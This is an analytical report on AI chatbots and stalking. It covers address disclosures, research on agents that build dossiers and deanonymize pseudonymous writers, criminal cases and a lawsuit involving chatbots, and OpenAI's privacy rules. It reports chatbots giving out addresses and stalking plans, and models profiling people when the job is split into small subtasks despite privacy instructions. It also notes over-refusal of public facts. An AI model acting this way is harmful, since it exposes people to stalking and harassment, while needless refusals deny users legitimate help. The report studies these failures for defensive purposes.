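At least some of the addresses came from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, Sherman (2026) points out that Grok named the broker in answers that Futurism published as screenshots. People-search brokers copy public records, link them to a named person and sell the result, often for a few dollars or even cents, and they rarely vet buyers seriously. Sherman writes that abusers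 have used these companies for decades to find, stalk and even murder people.

Sherman describes three ways chatbot companies can add to this problem. Their chatbots can give out an address or explain where to find one, and the companies can lobby to keep the scraping of public records legal. Sherman expects little progress on lobbying because the companies also rely on scraped data to train their models.

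Sherman asked four other assistants (Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI) for "someone's home address", and all declined. This is weak evidence of a safeguard, because the request didn't name anyone, so there was no address to give.

When Sherman followed up by asking where else people could find addresses, Gemini named four people-search sites. ChatGPT described types of sources, starting with asking the person directly, and invited the user to explain why they wanted the address. It named brokers only when Sherman asked for a list. Sherman considers ChatGPT's answer slightly better because it left the user an extra step, but acknowledges that anyone could find the same sites with a search engine.

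It seems acceptable for an assistant to explain that property records exist, since reporters and tenants need to know this and a librarian would tell them. Searching those records for a named woman is more serious, because the assistant then does work that the user might have been unwilling or unable to do.

In May 2026, the journalist Matt Novak tested five chatbots by asking for his own contact details. Novak (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* that ChatGPT supplied a real phone number and a home address, both out of date. They seemed to come from a PDF of a freedom of information request he filed in 2016. When he asked for a number in California, ChatGPT gave one belonging to a different Matt Novak. Grok refused to give a phone number, even when Novak said it was a matter of life and death. It also recognised that he was asking for his own. Claude, Perplexity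 and Gemini refused as well.

Grok and ChatGPT seem to have swapped behavior since Futurism's test, but Novak's test covered only one person, a journalist with many public contact details, and mostly concerned phone numbers. It can't show that xAI had fixed Grok's handling of addresses or that OpenAI had weakened ChatGPT's.

Novak's results also show that an assistant that refuses to give out phone numbers must still decide how to handle requests to identify a number's owner. When Novak typed in a number that he gives out freely, Gemini correctly named him as its owner. That kind of search could help a woman identify someone who keeps making threatening calls, or help a jealous man find out whose number is on his girlfriend's phone.

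ChatGPT probably found Novak's PDF through a web search. If so, removing personal data from its training material would not have prevented the disclosure, though some people have suggested that chatbots disclose phone numbers because their training data contains them. Novak also summarises a report by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review about a software developer in Israel who began receiving customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Guo's article also covered ongoing research into how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

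Assistants can also refuse too much. *ToolSmith* (2026), a paper on agents that search with text and images, found that GPT-5 declined some questions about who a person was or where a researcher worked, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. As a result, GPT-5 scored below small open models on some tests. An employer's name is usually much less sensitive than a home address, so a company that blocks identity questions in general may inconvenience honest users without protecting the most sensitive information.

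### Building a dossier from a name

Futurism and Novak mostly asked simple questions. Chen and colleagues studied what an agent could assemble through repeated searches. They recruited 30 consenting first authors of papers from a computer science conference and gave the agent only each person's name and main affiliation.

The agent worked in a loop. A language model wrote search queries, picked out promising results and extracted facts from the pages. It added the facts to a profile, correcting or deleting entries that new evidence contradicted, then looked for gaps and wrote new queries to fill them. The researchers checked every fact by hand.

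They also gave the same task to ordinary chatbots and to some companies' research agents. The table shows how often selected models refused.

| Model | No web search | Web search | Company's research agent | Researchers' loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | Not tested | 30% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
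| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Chen and colleagues conclude that commercial models lacked a safeguard against such requests once they could search. The drop to 0% doesn't necessarily mean that search made the models less cautious. Without search, even the models that answered gave almost no correct facts, so some refusals may have been statements that the model had no information about the person.

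Answering wasn't always wrong, either. A conference organiser might use the same name and affiliation to request a speaker's biography. A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the assistant wrote that biography or a list of the speaker's relatives and habits.

Google's research agent, which runs on Gemini, refused every request, but the same model refused only 3% inside the researchers' loop. The loop divided the job into small tasks, such as rating a search result or extracting facts from a page, and none of these looks much like an attempt to profile someone. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks, the models still carried out nearly every step.

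#### Accuracy and the human comparison

In the best runs, about 93% of the facts the loop found were correct with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92% with GPT-4o. With two other models, its accuracy was below 80%. The loop's main advantage was the number of facts it found. GPT-4o was just as accurate when used as an ordinary chatbot with search and extra reasoning, but it found only about nine facts per person, compared with 70 in the loop.

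At 93% accuracy, about seven of the roughly 96 facts Gemini collected per person were wrong. Someone who recognised most of the facts in a dossier might trust the false ones as well, which could matter if that person were an employer or a suspicious partner.

The human analysts found about 15 facts per person and made no errors. The analysts, whom the paper calls experts, were three doctoral students in computer science who spent an average of 18 minutes on each person. A professional investigator might have found more, and the students might have too if they had kept searching. The comparison shows that an agent can collect more than a capable amateur does in a short search, but not that agents outperform trained investigators.

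#### The ten-minute claim

According to the paper's summary, accuracy exceeds 90% within ten minutes for under $3. The researchers report that cost for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took almost 21 minutes per person, longer than the students. GPT-4o took just over five minutes and also exceeded 90% accuracy, but refused 30% of the time. The summary's claim is therefore true of some runs, but not of the most accurate one.

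A second study supports the claim better. The researchers recruited 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations and ran the loop with GPT-4.1. It took about six minutes per person and found around 68 facts, of which the volunteers confirmed 92%.

That accuracy is surprisingly high, given that the same model had reached only 79% with the conference authors. Perhaps the volunteers accepted inferences that a researcher would have rejected without a source. They could also confirm private facts that an outsider could not check, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

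Chen and colleagues acknowledge that half their main participants were scholars, whose names, employers and publications are unusually easy to find. Someone with a common name and few public accounts would probably be harder to profile. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones would probably search better, though their developers may have trained them to refuse more often.

### Finding the name behind an anonymous text

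An agent can also start with what someone has written and look for the author's name. This matters to people who use a pseudonym to discuss an illness or describe an abusive marriage.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All had linked their profiles to a LinkedIn page, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to identify the person from what remained. It correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and made no guess in most other cases. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

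People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so an agent would probably identify fewer users who are trying to. Lermen and colleagues argue that it should still make wrong guesses at about the same rate, which would make its answers much less reliable. If it again made 25 wrong guesses but correctly identified only 34 of 338 people (10%), more than two-fifths of its identifications would be wrong.

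The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent seemed to identify nine of 33. The interviews came with no list of correct names, so the researchers had to judge each match themselves.

#### How AgentDoxx works

In *AGENTDOXX* (October 2026), Wen and Li addressed this problem by creating interviews whose subjects' identities they already knew. They started with 822 people who had identified themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives and work. A language model extracted facts about each person from web pages they had linked to, then wrote a fictional interview about how that person used AI at work. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. In a separate test, people trying to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

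Wen and Li tested 15 configurations of nine models, varying how much the models reasoned and whether they could search the web. The five best configurations identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% without searching, so turning off search would reduce the risk but not remove it.

Finding a page that named the subject was the hardest part. Once the name appeared in the search results, the models identified the person 91% of the time. They did best with professors, whose university and research topics can together identify one person, and worst with actors, who share film credits with large casts.

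The models' confidence ratings made the method more useful to an attacker. In six configurations with search, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct. A stalker could ignore the uncertain answers and act on the rest, and someone with a long list of targets could pursue only the easiest ones.

These rates do not apply to the general public, because everyone in the test had chosen to publish information about themselves. Wen and Li also searched for the subjects of all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that stayed consistent when they repeated the search. A stronger model would probably have found more, since this part of the study relied mainly on a smaller one. Still, the synthetic interviews appear to be much easier to trace than real ones, given the gap between 48% and 3.4%.

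#### What a privacy instruction changed

To test possible defences, Wen and Li selected 143 interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had identified, so average accuracy started high, at 75.1%. Masking named people, places and organisations reduced it only to 62.0%, because ordinary descriptions of the interviewees' jobs and projects were still enough to identify them. Telling the models not to identify anyone reduced it to 21.6%.

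| Configuration | Correct without the instruction | Correct with the instruction | Searches still returned the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning setting | 95.1% | 0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.5% | 0% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |
| Average of all 12 | 75.1% | 21.6% | 44% |

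Results for individual models varied widely around the average. The instruction almost completely stopped some of the most capable models from naming people, but Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more people than before. A company can't assume that an instruction tested on one model will work on another.

In 37% of the cases where the models withheld the name, their searches had already returned it. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0%, but Gemini's searches found the subject more than three times as often. Auditors who read only the final answers would miss this difference.

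A name that stays in a hidden search log does the subject little direct harm, but an assistant that displays its sources might show the user a link to the subject's own page. The wording of a refusal can also reveal who the person is. In 58% of the answers that withheld a name, the model still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for the user to find them with an ordinary search.

The instruction worked much better here than the similar one in Chen and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because Wen and Li openly asked the models to identify someone, which clearly conflicted with the instruction, while each model in Chen and colleagues' loop received only a small part of the job. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can block such systems, because the separate steps resemble ordinary summarising, searching and ranking.

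People can also run open-weight models without any privacy instruction, and two of the five best configurations used open-weight models. An instruction is therefore most useful against someone who types a direct request into a mainstream assistant. Many harmful requests may still be of this kind, since few jealous partners are likely to build their own search agent.

### Whether public facts are fair to collect

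The main argument for answering such requests is that the facts are already public. Novak recalls that American cities once delivered every home a book listing most residents' phone numbers and addresses, and nobody found this strange. Harrison Dupré notes that people-search databases generally don't violate federal privacy law. An assistant's refusal leaves the information in those databases and may disadvantage a reporter who can't afford a subscription.

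The phone book is a poor comparison for what Grok produced. A phone book covered one area, so a reader had to know roughly where someone lived. It also didn't list a person's employer, previous homes or children. Sherman similarly points out that far more people can get an address from a paper record in a government filing cabinet once a broker sells it, as happens when courthouse records move online.

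A dossier can also contain conclusions that nobody published. Chen and colleagues describe a volunteer who posted about cafés near work, weekends in another city and meals at expensive restaurants. None of the posts was sensitive, but the agent combined them to work out the volunteer's weekly travel routine, the location of the family home and an approximate income. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed that all three were right. The argument that the facts were already public does not apply to these conclusions, because the volunteer had never disclosed them.

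A survey of 60 people found a similar distinction. Participants considered it more invasive for a stranger to combine information from several sources than to find a plainly stated fact, but they disagreed widely about whether investigating public information invaded privacy at all. These views may be consistent, since a person can accept that anyone may read a post about a café and still object when someone uses a year of such posts to predict where they will be on Saturday.

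People often have little control over what becomes public about them. Chen and colleagues quote a Chinese student whose university published articles with the student's photograph and course details, despite objections from the student. In their second study, 75% of the volunteers found information published without their consent. It would be unfair to treat these people's failure to keep information off the internet as consent to a dossier.

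The volunteers' experience is also an argument for letting agents build dossiers. Most supported the audit, and the researchers used the results to help some of them get pages removed. A stalking victim might want the same help to find out what her former partner could learn about her. An assistant that refuses every dossier would turn her away, but one that accepts "this is me" as proof would also help the former partner. Asking her to prove her identity might be reasonable, since an audit is rarely urgent and the check would also protect her.

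The strongest practical objection to refusing is that a determined person can find the information anyway. Lermen and colleagues say that their agent used clues a skilled investigator would also have noticed, but that the search took much less effort. They argue that this ends "practical obscurity", the protection people had because identifying them took too much effort.

Saving time and money matters most when someone has many targets. At the students' pace, profiling 1,000 people would take about 300 hours. At Chen and colleagues' price, an agent could do it for under $3,000, running many searches at once. For a man obsessed with one woman, 18 minutes of work is hardly an obstacle, so an assistant's refusal would protect her only if he lacked the skill to search or gave up easily. Some people do lack that skill, like the participants in the Allegheny County study who couldn't find an address.

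An assistant can take account of this without treating every public fact as secret. It can say where a researcher works or summarise a councillor's voting record. For a private individual, it should not combine a home address with relatives, routines and past addresses when given only a name, or identify someone who writes under a pseudonym. If several people share a name, it should stop instead of listing them all.

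These limits will sometimes hinder people with good reasons, such as a woman who needs her former partner's address for a restraining order form. An assistant can't tell her from a man pretending to be in her position. It can still help her complete the rest of the form and explain how to ask the court or a victims' service what to do without the address.

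## Stalking campaigns in which chatbots were used

Finding someone's address can be one step in a stalking campaign that lasts months or years. Federal prosecutors in Ohio, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania have charged men whose alleged campaigns involved chatbots, and a woman in California has sued OpenAI over an alleged campaign by her former boyfriend. James Florence admitted the facts of the Massachusetts case, and Brett Dadig pleaded guilty in Pennsylvania. The claims about Simon Tuck in Ohio and the former boyfriend in California are still allegations.

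### The charges against Simon Tuck

Tuck, of Findlay, Ohio, allegedly harassed two men and their families from about November 2025 to February 2026. Court Watch, which reports on court records, described an FBI affidavit about one of the men, whose wife exercised and exchanged texts with Tuck. The FBI alleges that Tuck secretly filmed her working out in his garage and "swatted" the couple's home by making a false emergency report to send police there. He also allegedly told the husband's employer anonymously that the man was a child abuser and a drug addict, and posed as the husband to threaten suicide and a mass shooting.

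In January 2026, the month Grok's public edits of women's photographs caused an outcry, the FBI obtained a warrant for Tuck's conversations with Grok. According to the affidavit, the FBI received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who "closely resembled" the wife. The FBI says Tuck also used Grok to write a complaint about the husband, which reached the husband's employer.

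A federal grand jury indicted Tuck for stalking, false information and hoaxes, and threatening communications. Each count carries up to five years in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio announced the charges in *Ohio Man Charged with Stalking, Making Threatening Communications, and Submitting False Reports* (2026), which doesn't mention Grok or list a separate charge for making the videos. The announcement was last updated on 9 March 2026, and nobody seems to have reported a plea, trial or sentence since.

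### A description without a name

The prompt quoted in the affidavit describes a woman's appearance but doesn't name her. A filter that blocks sexual requests about named people would therefore have missed it, and so would a filter on uploaded photographs, because the user needed only a text description. A face register like YouTube's would help only if the woman had enrolled and the video resembled her closely enough to match.

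Even a person reading the prompt could not have known that the user had someone in mind, because the few details of hair and build fit a huge number of women and could have described an invented character. Court Watch calls the results nonconsensual videos of a woman Tuck knew, but the affidavit, as quoted, claims only a close resemblance.

How much such a video harms the woman depends partly on whether the user shares it. She may never find out if he keeps it to himself, but if he sends it to her colleagues, a resemblance may be enough to convince them. Court Watch doesn't report that Tuck shared the videos.

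The only reliable way to prevent this use is to refuse all photorealistic pornography, because then the assistant doesn't have to determine whether the woman is real. That rule also denies adults material about people who don't exist. A company that permits such material has to rely on clues elsewhere in the conversation, such as a complaint that the woman doesn't look enough like a friend's wife.

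The complaint to the employer is difficult for a different reason, because it presumably identified the husband. People have good reasons to report colleagues, and Grok could not check whether the accusations were true. An assistant can ask what the user personally saw, leave out claims the user can't support, and refuse to write the same complaint in the voices of several witnesses. These steps would do little harm to an honest complainant, since employers are more likely to believe a specific first-hand account.

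### The chatbots James Florence built

Florence's chatbots were much easier to recognise as harmful. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admitted using a woman's name, picture and personal information to create at least three chatbots on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. A chatbot could give her real home address to strangers who asked where she lived and invite them over. GigaLaw's *Man Pleads Guilty to Cyberstalking Using AI Chatbots* identifies the platforms as CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, which let users design their own characters.

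Florence supplied his victim's address himself, so a model trained only to avoid looking up addresses would not have protected her. But the platforms had her name, her address and the character's sexual role together. Sexual role-play doesn't require anyone's real address, so the platforms could have rejected the character without knowing anything about Florence's past.

Florence's campaign began long before generative AI. He admitted that by 2011 he was posting pictures that put a woman's face on other women's semi-nude bodies. He targeted more than a dozen women over 16 years, using 62 accounts across nearly 30 platforms, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025). Prosecutors describe his thousands of fake images as "AI-generated or photoshopped", so it isn't clear how many involved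 AI. The chatbots added the ability to answer strangers in the woman's name while Florence was doing something else.

Between 2018 and 2024, Florence also made about 1,100 Google searches, roughly three a week, combining another victim's name with sexual or degrading terms. He set up alerts on a data-aggregating site for changes to two other women's biographical details. An AI agent could now do this monitoring continuously. But a woman who fears that someone has posted sexual images of her might run the same searches and set the same alerts for her own name.

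### What Brett Dadig said about ChatGPT

Dadig, who recorded a podcast about his search for a wife, harassed women he met mostly at gyms. *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2025) lists allegations involving 11 victims in five states. He allegedly turned up at their homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations, and threatened violence. He also allegedly violated court orders that two of them had obtained against him.

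Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 of the 14 counts on 19 March 2026. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, as reported in WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). His lawyer told the court that he had been severely mentally ill at the time, according to TribLive.

ChatGPT's part in the case is less certain than the crimes. According to Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*, the indictment describes ChatGPT as Dadig's "therapist" and "best friend" and says it encouraged him to continue his podcast despite the "haters" and to visit more gyms. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* makes clear that this encouragement was Dadig's own claim. His guilty plea doesn't settle what ChatGPT wrote, and FindLaw notes that prosecutors did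 not accuse OpenAI of wrongdoing.

Suggesting a gym as a place to meet people is harmless advice for most users, but it would have been reckless if Dadig had mentioned that gyms had banned him or that women had gone to court. An assistant might have learned this by asking what the "haters" objected to before encouraging him to ignore them.

### Jane Doe's lawsuit against OpenAI

In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. Her lawyers' *Complaint* (Edelson PC, 2026) alleges that the model GPT-4o encouraged his delusion that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. After she ended the relationship, he allegedly had ChatGPT write dozens of psychological reports about her and sent some to her family, friends and colleagues. One gave him an "integrity score" of 96% and her 26%.

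ChatGPT could have discussed the breakup with him without diagnosing the woman from his account alone. The scores made his accusations look like the results of an examination, though nobody had examined her.

The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports that Doe wants to bar ChatGPT from producing diagnostic psychological analyses of identifiable people. A broad ban could also stop ChatGPT from telling a woman whether her husband's behaviour fits a known pattern of abuse. A ban on only scores and clinical-style reports would affect fewer honest users.

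Doe did not have the chat logs when she sued. Her lawyers relied on the reports, her former boyfriend's descriptions of his chats, and his emails with OpenAI, on which he had secretly copied her. The complaint is therefore better evidence of what ChatGPT produced than of what he asked for.

According to the emails, OpenAI deactivated his account on 28 August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal that day but restored the account the next day, telling him the deactivation had been a mistake. Within days, he sent OpenAI a link to a report that gave Doe's full name. The company replied about his trouble logging in.

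Doe's lawyers say that a human reviewer restored the account even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Their evidence for that title is a screenshot the user sent on about 25 September, almost four weeks later, so the conversation may not have existed at the time of the review. The reviewer may also have checked only for weapons, and so could have been right about those but missed the harassment.

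Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, then ordered his release on 8 April because the state had failed to move him to a mental health facility in time.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it suspended his account that same day, when it was first informed of the situation. But the complaint quotes a reply OpenAI sent Doe in November 2025, so both can be true only if "the situation" meant something more recent, such as his release. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. This emergency order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

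### One message, one conversation, one account

The table shows what each company's system could have seen. Except in Florence's case, it relies on allegations or on the user's own account.

| Case | One message | One conversation | Account history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuck | A sexual video of an unnamed woman, or a complaint about a man | Any remark linking the woman to someone he knew | About 200 videos and the complaint |
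| Florence | A sexual character with a real woman's name and address | Strangers asking the character where she lives | Several characters based on her |
| Dadig | A question about where to meet women | The objections he called "haters" | Bans and court orders, if he mentioned them |
| Doe's former boyfriend | A request to assess a former partner | One-sided accusations becoming a clinical-style report | Dozens of reports about one woman |

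Some requests are clear enough for an assistant to refuse without any account history. Harrison Dupré reported that in Futurism's December 2025 test, Grok answered direct requests of this kind with detailed stalking plans, including map links to hotels where the user might "surprise" a celebrity.

Looking at a longer period of use would have helped most in Doe's case. One angry report about a former partner could come from anyone after a bad breakup, but dozens over several months suggest a fixation. The later reports were also more elaborate, according to the complaint.

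Even the full history might not have been enough in Tuck's case. It would have contained sexual videos of an unnamed woman and a complaint about a man, but nothing to show that the two were married unless Tuck had said so. Dadig had many targets, so software that counted mentions of one person might have missed him as well. The more useful sign would have been that women in city after city objected to his behaviour.

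Sometimes the number of images a user generates should be enough to prompt a review of the account. A lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *Man Dies by Suicide After Using Grok AI* (2026) alleges that Grok generated about 7,000 sexual abuse images of one user's stepdaughter and that xAI failed to stop it. Grok should have refused the first request, and if the allegation is true, xAI also missed thousands of later chances to notice the account.

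### The cost of watching whole accounts

Repeated interest in one person is common among people who are not stalking anyone. Parents worry about a child, carers ask about a patient, and bereaved people write about someone they have lost. Victims of stalking may show this pattern most strongly, since they have to record what their stalker does day after day.

Suppose 100 of an assistant's one million users are stalking someone, and a detector flags 80 of them along with 1% of everyone else. It would flag 10,079 accounts, and fewer than one in 100 would belong to a stalker. If reviewers spent 15 minutes on each account, they would need about 2,500 hours and would read thousands of innocent people's conversations about their families, illnesses and breakups.

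Requiring a second sign, such as an attempt to contact someone who has blocked the user, would make the flags more reliable. If this caught only 50 of the stalkers, half the total, but cut false flags to one user in 10,000, reviewers would read about 150 accounts, a third of them belonging to stalkers.

A company could also review a user's old conversations only after the current one contains a threat or a victim sends a report, and then read only the parts about the victim. This would have let OpenAI investigate Doe's report without scanning every user's account for signs of obsession.

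Keeping conversations for longer is also risky because other people can obtain them. The FBI got Tuck's prompts with a warrant, and Judge Kahn ordered OpenAI to give a mentally ill man's logs to lawyers for his former girlfriend. Both disclosures seem justified, but a violent man could use a custody dispute to seek his wife's conversations about how to leave him.

Even thorough monitoring covers only one company's service. Florence spread his campaign across nearly 30 platforms, so no single company could see all of it. Companies could find more such campaigns by sharing the names of users and targets, but they would then be compiling files on the people they meant to protect.

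### When a victim reports a user

Doe wrote to OpenAI on 13 November 2025. She gave her former boyfriend's name and email address, described the reports and asked the company to ban him permanently. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information. She says she heard nothing more. According to the complaint, her former boyfriend used ChatGPT on 31 December to encode a death threat, which he sent to her and her family.

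A company has reason to check such reports before acting. Tuck allegedly sent false accusations to an employer and the police, and a stalker could make similar accusations to an AI company to get his victim's account closed. But OpenAI could have easily checked Doe's claim, because the man had already sent the company a report with her name on it.

After a plausible complaint, a company could preserve the relevant conversations, have a human review them, and block the account from producing anything further about the person who complained. This is milder than a ban, so a false complaint would do less harm to the user. The user could still get around the block by describing her without naming her, or by opening another account if the company doesn't check identities. The company should also tell her whether it has acted, which it can do without showing her the user's conversations.

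In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Doe's lawyers also asked for OpenAI to tell her if the man tried to use ChatGPT, and to notify the police and any other potential victims named in his logs. A warning could save someone who doesn't know she is in danger. But Doe would learn little about the man's intentions from a login attempt, and warning everyone named in an angry conversation could frighten people who were never at risk.

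Social networks can also fail victims who report abuse. One of Florence's victims had someone ask Twitter, now X, to remove an account impersonating her. The company refused, and the account was still public in February 2025, five months after Florence's arrest.

### When a company calls the police

Lopez (2026) writes in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* that OpenAI alerted the FBI after Darren Zhou, a former financial analyst in Florida who was threatening his former girlfriend, used ChatGPT to plan her kidnapping, sexual assault and murder. Zhou pleaded guilty in the resulting stalking case and received eight years' probation.

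A plan to kill a particular person is a much clearer reason to call the police than a hostile psychological report. The Zhou case shows that a company can detect such a plan and report it, but it doesn't show how often companies miss such plans or report harmless people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a separate lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues there that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, though a company can take that position and still choose to report some users.

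Mistaken reports can also be dangerous, because they may send armed officers to the home of a novelist or someone in a mental health crisis, the same danger that a swatting call creates on purpose. It therefore seems reasonable for a company to report a user to the police without being asked only when a trained reviewer finds a credible threat to an identifiable person. For less specific conduct, the company can restrict the account and keep the evidence in case the victim goes to the police.

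That evidence helps only if investigators can get it. X supplied Tuck's prompts in response to an American warrant, but victims in several other Grok cases said X had not answered police requests, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026). Some of the suspects were anonymous or overseas, and an account's records may be the only way to identify them.

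## What company rules tell the models to do

Company rules can settle some of these questions in advance, such as whether a chatbot may score a former partner's integrity. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta have published rules that protect private people, but most of those rules are addressed to users. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published long documents on how their models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

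### Rules for users and rules for models

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids compiling a dossier "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". A rule for users can depend on purpose because users know what they intend. Claude can't tell from a six-word request whether a man looking for his former partner is breaking the rule, though Anthropic can suspend his account if evidence emerges later.

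OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, also govern users. They prohibit collecting or distributing people's private information without authorisation, and using someone's realistic likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can rely only on the current interaction, and rarely has information about the user's full situation or what will happen to its answer. The company gives this as one reason for writing specific rules even for models that could work out a good response themselves.

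Neither kind of document is evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI usually aims for the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow it. In May 2026, for example, ChatGPT gave Matt Novak an old home address, although OpenAI had barred such answers since at least the previous October.

### OpenAI's privacy rule

The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to refuse requests for people's private or sensitive details, even when those details are available online. Which details count as private or sensitive depends partly on context. For public figures, the assistant should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. It should also cite sources for personal data when possible, which could help a user notice that a phone number belongs to a different Matt Novak.

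Under the rule, an address isn't fair to disclose just because a broker already sells it. The rule doesn't define "private" or "sensitive", so their meaning depends largely on the examples.

In the first example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The assistant should give the office contact details, and OpenAI counts a refusal on privacy grounds as a violation. When the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the assistant should decline, but can offer to help the user reach the mayor through official channels.

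Another user wants a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas. The assistant should provide one with contact details. Most estate agents are private individuals, but they advertise their work numbers because they want strangers to call. OpenAI therefore considers why the information is public as well as whether the person is famous, much as contextual integrity recommends. The same reasoning would not justify sharing an agent's home address.

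The third user wants to propose a business partnership to Acme, a fictional company, and asks for every employee's email address, home address, phone number, social security number and credit card details. The assistant should decline to share the sensitive details and suggest another way to start the conversation. OpenAI lists two wrong responses: a bare refusal, and one in which the assistant collects names from professional networking sites, guesses email addresses, sends messages to see which ones bounce, and looks up homes on a city property map.

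The Acme request is too easy in one respect, because proposing a partnership doesn't require anyone's credit card number. A harder version would ask only for the sales staff's names and work email addresses. In the sample reply, the assistant declines to give home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and card details, but doesn't mention email addresses. It seems reasonable to provide email addresses that the company publishes for sales enquiries, and not to guess the rest.

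None of these examples involves a user with a good reason to want a private person's home address. The Model Spec says its rules on restricted and sensitive content, which include the privacy rule, have no "good cause" exception. In the mayor example, the assistant may ask about the user's purpose, but only to suggest a suitable official channel. The assistant would therefore refuse to give the address to a process server, just as it would to the former partner. This avoids rewarding people who lie about their jobs, but it makes the assistant less useful to people with a lawful reason to trace someone.

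### Who can change the rules

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules are at the top, followed by system rules, which OpenAI can adjust for a particular product. Instructions from developers who build on OpenAI's models come next, then those from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override.

The privacy rule is a root rule, so neither developers nor users can turn it off. For example, a people-search company could not override it by instructing the model to disclose home addresses to customers.

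Protection against insults is weaker. The assistant should avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals by default, but a user can explicitly ask for it if the request breaks no other rule. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding professor asks for jokes at his own expense. A user who asks for jokes about a colleague, however, is giving up someone else's protection. In another example, a user complains that a colleague types slowly, and the assistant should sympathise without mocking the colleague. That user hadn't asked for mockery, so the example doesn't cover explicit requests for it.

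The rule against erotica is a system rule, which lets OpenAI relax it for adults in some products. The company wrote in 2025 that it was exploring this while keeping "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

### Text that users supply

The Model Spec tells the assistant to translate, summarise, classify or reformat text that the user provides, even when it would refuse to produce the same information itself. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the assistant should make it.

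OpenAI reasons that the assistant adds little risk because users already have the text and could do most of these tasks with other tools. The assistant should assume the user has the right to share the material. It must not add new restricted content, infer missing parts, or follow a link to retrieve more.

This allowance especially helps victims of abuse. A woman could upload two years of messages from her former partner and ask the assistant to translate the threats and put them in date order for her lawyer, which it couldn't do if it refused to process his private information.

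The same allowance would help a man who had copied his girlfriend's messages from her phone. OpenAI's terms forbid users from violating other people's rights, but the assistant would assume he had permission. The company relies on measures outside the model to address such misuse, such as monitoring for unusual activity and responding to reports.

The allowance would not cover writing new messages in her voice, which would add material, or working out her new address from scattered hints, which would mean inferring something the text doesn't state. It also would not cover an integrity score like the one Jane Doe's former boyfriend allegedly obtained, because scoring her would go beyond summarising.

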